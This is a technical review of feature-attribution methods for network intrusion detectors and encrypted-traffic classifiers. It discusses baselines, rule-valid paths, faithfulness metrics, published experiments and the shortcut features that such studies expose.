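| Detector | Output for UDP | Output for TCP | Score of t | Score of u |
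|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| t + 4tu | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

In a real flow, either t or u is 0, so the extra term 4tu is also 0. Between the endpoints of the path, it is positive. Its slopes add 2 to the score of t and subtract 2 from the score of u. These changes cancel, so both pairs of scores add up to 1. The detectors give the same output on all real traffic, but their explanations differ considerably. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this because the detectors disagree about impossible flows, as the two graph networks for the same chemical motif did.

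A baseline of zeros has a similar problem. It represents a flow with no protocol, and the midpoint of the path from it to a TCP flow is a flow that is half TCP and no other protocol.

A straight path preserves some relationships between features. If the longest packet is at least as long as the average one at both endpoints, the same holds everywhere in between. But a rate can stop matching the packet count and duration, even though it is a continuous feature. Suppose the baseline flow has 10 packets in 1 second and the input has 100 packets in 100 seconds, so their rates are 10 and 1 packets per second. Halfway along the path, the record has 55 packets, a duration of 50.5 seconds and a rate of 5.5, but 55 packets in 50.5 seconds is a rate of about 1.1.

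### The rule-valid set and the invariance theorem

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, call an explanation method domain-blind if its result can depend on how the model responds to records that break the rules. Their audit, from November 2026, defines a rule-valid set, which contains every encoded record that satisfies all the declared rules. There are four kinds:

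| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | Durations are never negative, and the protocol columns hold a permitted pattern |
| Order | The longest packet ≥ the average ≥ the shortest |
| Gate | If the protocol isn't TCP, all flags that only TCP uses are 0 |
| Derived | The range of packet lengths is the longest minus the shortest |

A record can satisfy these rules and still be impossible. For example, none of the rules in the table excludes a flow in which two packets carry ten million bytes. El-Mahmoud and colleagues therefore distinguish between rule-valid records, records that resemble observed traffic, and records that some real packet trace could produce. Their experiments check only the declared rules.

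LIME and SHAP query a model for its outputs, while Integrated Gradients queries it for gradients along the method's path. According to the theorem, a method that queries models only on rule-valid records will produce the same explanation for any two models that return the same result for every such query.

The proof follows the queries in order. The first query is the same for both models because the method has not yet received any answers. Both models give the same answer, so the second query is also the same, and so on until the method stops. It then has the same information about both models, so it must return the same scores. If the method makes random choices, we use the same ones for both models.

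Conversely, if the model's answer about a rule-breaking record can change the scores, its answers about rule-valid records don't determine the explanation. The possible difference is still limited when a method only sometimes leaves the rule-valid set. For example, if it does so in 5% of its runs on one of the models, the two models' explanations can differ in at most 5% of runs.

The condition is strict for Integrated Gradients, because the two models must have equal gradients as well as equal outputs. The detectors t and t + 4tu don't meet it. They give the same output for a real TCP flow, but their slopes with respect to u are 0 and 4. El-Mahmoud and colleagues make the same point with the functions 0 and v, which are equal wherever v is 0 but have different slopes there.

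The theorem guarantees consistency between models but doesn't establish faithfulness in any of the three senses. A method that gave every column the same score would also be consistent. The useful part is the diagnosis, which gives an analyst reason to check which records a method queried before trusting the scores.

### A new reference and a new path

The audit changes four methods, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, so that they respect more of the rules. For Integrated Gradients, the procedure is:

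1. As the baseline, take a real training record whose logit is as close as possible to the decision threshold.
2. Move the continuous columns in a straight line from their baseline values to their final values, while the discrete columns keep their baseline values. Score the continuous columns by adding up gradients as usual.
3. Switch each group of discrete columns, such as the protocol, to its final value in one step. Score the group by how much the output changes.

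The scores still add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, if the integral is exact. In the example with the two detectors, switching from UDP to TCP in one step raises both outputs by 1, so the protocol as a whole scores 1 for both detectors. The impossible flows no longer affect the result.

Because the baseline lies near the threshold, the scores show what moved the flow clearly to one side of it. This helps an analyst who wants to know why a detector raised an alarm. Usually, a baseline is instead expected to contain no signal and give an output near 0.

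A drawback of the new procedure is that the scores can depend on the order in which the discrete groups switch, and someone has to choose that order. If the output rises only when both the protocol and another discrete column have their final values, whichever switches second gets all the credit. Integrated Gradients would have divided the credit equally between two symmetric inputs.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues state that controlling the discrete columns in this way does not certify that the whole path stays within the rule-valid set. For example, the procedure allows a UDP baseline for a TCP input. If the detector treats the number of TCP flags as a continuous column, the flag count rises in the second step while the protocol is still UDP, which breaks the gate rule. Rates can also become inconsistent, as before. The theorem therefore doesn't automatically cover the new version of Integrated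 Gradients. For LIME and one version of SHAP, however, the audit repairs each altered record before the model receives it.

### Why faithfulness fell from 0.57 to 0.43

El-Mahmoud and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on network flows: a fully connected neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds gradient-boosted trees. The flows came from four public datasets, NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The researchers applied Integrated Gradients only to the neural network. The usual version of the method had a baseline of zeros and a straight path.

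To measure faithfulness, they replaced the highest-scored columns with average values and recorded how far the score for the true class fell. They then calculated the correlation between these falls and the sizes of the attribution scores. Averaged over the four datasets, the results for the neural network were:

| Method | Usual version | Protocol-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
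| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

The lower figure for Integrated Gradients need not mean that the explanations got worse, because the test can give the model impossible flows. If 80% of flows use TCP and the rest use UDP, replacing the protocol columns with their averages produces a flow that is 0.8 TCP and 0.2 UDP. The test then measures the model's response to such a flow, which the protocol-aware version tries to leave out. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that replacing columns with averages can violate relations between the columns, and they prove a corollary that extends their theorem to such tests.

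The test and the scores also measure different things. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two columns, and the flow has values of 1 and 0.4 in them.

| Comparison | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Scores against zeros | 1 | 0.4 |
| Scores against a record near the threshold, (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Falls when average values, (0.2, 0.3), replace the columns | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The scores in the first two rows are both exact, but only the scores computed with a baseline of zeros rank the columns in the same order as the test. The choice of baseline alone causes the reversal, because the path doesn't affect the scores in a linear model.

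None of this shows that the protocol-aware scores are better. The experiments changed the baseline and the path together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the fall. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also haven't yet measured how often either version queries a rule-breaking record, which would be the most direct test of their idea.

Their other measurements for Integrated Gradients were mostly favourable:

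| Measure | Usual version | Protocol-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between repeated runs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Similarity of scores after an attack | 0.212 | 0.413 |
| Columns removed in a pruning test | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Change in weighted F1 after pruning | −2.25 points | −0.89 points |
| Time per explanation | 0.7 ms | 54.6 ms |

El-Mahmoud and colleagues attacked the classifier with FGSM, which changes each column slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. They then repaired the altered records to fit the rules and compared their scores with the original scores. The protocol-aware scores were more stable, but this doesn't show that they were correct.

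The pruning test removed columns with low average scores and trained new classifiers on the rest. Like ROAR, it provides more information about the task than about the original network. Even so, removing more columns while losing less accuracy is a practical advantage.

The protocol-aware versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.971 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Both use the same neural network and the same rule for choosing a baseline, so El-Mahmoud and colleagues rightly don't treat this agreement as an independent check.

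### Intrusion alerts at a university

Many organisations detect attacks with hand-written signatures, which produce far more alerts than people can investigate. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, trained a neural network to sort such alerts into important and irrelevant ones. Their data came from 60 days of human-labelled alerts at Tallinn University of Technology in early 2022. They used 10,000 groups of alerts from each class and held back a fifth for testing.

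The classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps an internal memory as it reads its input. It classified about 99.6% of the test cases correctly. Kalakoti and colleagues then compared four explanation methods on 2,000 cases. The main results were:

| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) | Overlap with analysts' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
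| LIME | 0.421 | 59.6% | 0.362 | 0.525 |
| SHAP | 0.396 | 64.5% | 0.025 | 0.474 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.176 | 73.7% | 0.177 | 0.341 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.756 | 78.4% | 0.001 | 0.675 |

The faithfulness correlation compares the total score of a random set of columns with the change in output when baseline values replace them. Monotonicity tests whether the model's probability responds consistently as columns are added in order of importance. Integrated Gradients came last on faithfulness correlation and second on monotonicity, although both measures belong to the change sense. Its faithfulness correlation had a standard deviation of 0.38, more than twice the mean, so the correlation was probably negative for many alerts.

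Kalakoti and colleagues recommend DeepLIFT for this task, and their results support the recommendation. It may not apply to other detectors, since the usual version of Integrated Gradients did slightly better than DeepLIFT in the protocol-aware audit.

The poor result for Integrated Gradients may also have a numerical cause. The experimenters explained softmax probabilities, and a classifier this accurate probably gives many probabilities close to 0 or 1. Explaining such a probability can take many gradient samples. The experimenters don't report how many they used, which baseline they chose or how closely the scores added up to the change in probability from the baseline.

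Several columns in this dataset, including the protocol and the ID of the signature that triggered the alert, are labels written as numbers. The protocol column contains 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP, so a path from one to the other passes through 11.5, which stands for no protocol. Some columns use −1 for a missing value, for example when an alert has no web address to compare with earlier ones. Kalakoti and colleagues rescaled every column to run from 0 to 1. A missing similarity then becomes 0, and a true similarity of 0 becomes 0.5 if the column's highest value was 1. A baseline of zeros would therefore compare the alert with one whose similarity values were missing, which is at least a reasonable meaning for "absence of information".

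The last column of the table compares the highest-scored features with five that the university's security analysts considered important. Integrated Gradients found only about a third of the five on average. Kalakoti and colleagues nevertheless consider the agreement strong and conclude that it validates the explanation methods. But agreement with experts measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the network. The network could have reached its accuracy using other features, in which case a faithful explanation would disagree with the analysts.

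### Language models that read flow records

In *Attribution-Driven Explainable Intrusion Detection with Encoder-Based Large Language Models*, Biswas, Hasan and colleagues (2026) wrote each flow record as text, with a phrase giving each column's name and value. They trained two language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, to sort the records into benign traffic, web attacks and DDoS attacks, which overwhelm a server with traffic from many machines. They applied Integrated Gradients to the token embeddings and traced the tokens' scores back to the original columns.

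The records came from CICIDS2017, one of the datasets in the protocol-aware audit. Removing exact copies reduced 1,188,333 records to 366,870, of which only 2,053 were web attacks. The experimenters used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. F1 scores were very high for both models:

| | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| F1 averaged over the three classes | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| F1 for web attacks | 0.913 | 0.972 |
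| Highest scores for benign traffic | Destination port | Low scores on nearly every column |
| Highest scores for DDoS | Longest outgoing packet | No column stands out |
| Highest scores for web attacks | Shortest gap between packets | Several timing and volume columns |

A destination port is a number that identifies the service a flow is addressed to, such as 443 for encrypted web pages. Biswas and colleagues warn that RoBERTa's reliance on the destination port may reflect a pattern in the dataset. Attackers often use the same ports as everyone else, so a detector that treats certain ports as a sign of safety could miss their traffic.

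They conclude that the models base their decisions on meaningful traffic behaviour and that DeBERTa's more distributed reliance is preferable. The evidence for this is weak. They didn't compare Integrated Gradients with any other attribution method, or replace or remove any column to see whether the predictions changed. Masking the port would have directly tested the claim about RoBERTa.

DeBERTa's low scores for DDoS are particularly hard to interpret. Biswas and colleagues suggest that the model combines many weak signals, some of them outside the 15 columns shown. That may be right, but inaccurate integration or an unsuitable baseline could also produce low scores. They report neither the baseline they used nor the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the model's output.

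In the text format, column names are the same in every record, but their tokens can still get nonzero scores if the baseline doesn't contain them. Similarly, the constant bytes of the MS-DOS header could score highly without helping a detector distinguish the classes. To make a claim about the port's value, an analyst would need to separate the number's score from the score of the words around it.

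### Ports, sequence numbers and other shortcuts

Traffic classifiers often reach high accuracy by learning artefacts of data collection. *SoK* (2025), a survey of encrypted-traffic classifiers, sorts these artefacts by origin. Some header fields, such as addresses, can directly reveal the label. Others are tied to a particular session or the time of recording, so models that learn them may fail on new traffic.

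Cherepanov and colleagues examined ISCX VPN-nonVPN, a widely used dataset of traffic from applications such as Skype and Netflix. They described each flow by its two ports and its protocol. On average, 87% of an application's combinations occurred in no other application, and 78% of its packets belonged to flows with those combinations. A classifier could therefore identify many applications without reading the packets' content.

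They then tested how much a convolutional network depended on such fields. The network read the first 600 bytes of each packet. They had masked the addresses during training, and afterwards they also masked the ports and the TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers, which track the data sent in a connection.

| Classifier and fields | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network, only addresses masked | 93.6% |
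| Original network, all four kinds of field masked | 50.2% |
| New network, trained and tested with all four masked | 91.1% |
| Decision trees given only the ports and sequence number | 93.3% |

An intermediate step gave 87.9%, but the table and its caption differ on whether that step masked the ports or the sequence numbers, so we can't tell which mattered more.

The fall to 50.2% shows that the original network depended heavily on these fields, in the sense that changing them changed its decisions, although some of the fall may have occurred because masked packets are unlike the training data. The new network's 91.1% shows that the task doesn't require these fields, though the network may have learned other shortcuts.

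Sequence numbers can help a classifier because many researchers assign packets to the training and test sets at random, which puts packets from one flow in both. TCP starts counting from a different number in each connection, so packets with similar sequence numbers often come from the same flow. The classifier can then recognise a flow it saw in training without learning anything about the application. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, likewise warn that shortcut fields and overlap between training and test data can inflate results for encrypted traffic.

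Attribution has exposed some of these problems. Cherepanov and colleagues report that Luis-Bisbé and others used Grad-CAM in 2024 to reveal shortcuts and leaked data in packet classifiers. Cherepanov and colleagues' own activation maps showed that only the first bytes of the encrypted payload consistently contributed to the predictions. This makes sense, because properly encrypted data should look random and the first bytes may include unencrypted information about the connection. They had earlier restricted the input to the informative region without losing accuracy, which supports the claim that the remaining bytes are unnecessary but doesn't prove that the original network ignored them.

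But their evidence about ports came from counting and masking, and analysts can find many shortcuts without explaining a model. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) looks for them in the data. Addresses and ports ranked near the top for all three of its tasks: recognising VPN traffic, malware and encrypted applications. The malware data also had shortcuts in hardware addresses and the TCP window size, which limits how much data a sender may transmit before waiting.

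An attribution shows at most that a classifier relies on a field. Someone still has to judge whether the field will be as informative on another network. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues address this in *ShortcutCatcher* by using explanation methods and comparing how a model behaves on its training data and on a separate verification dataset. Combining the two is sensible because a port that identifies an application perfectly in the training data can be useless in traffic that someone else recorded.
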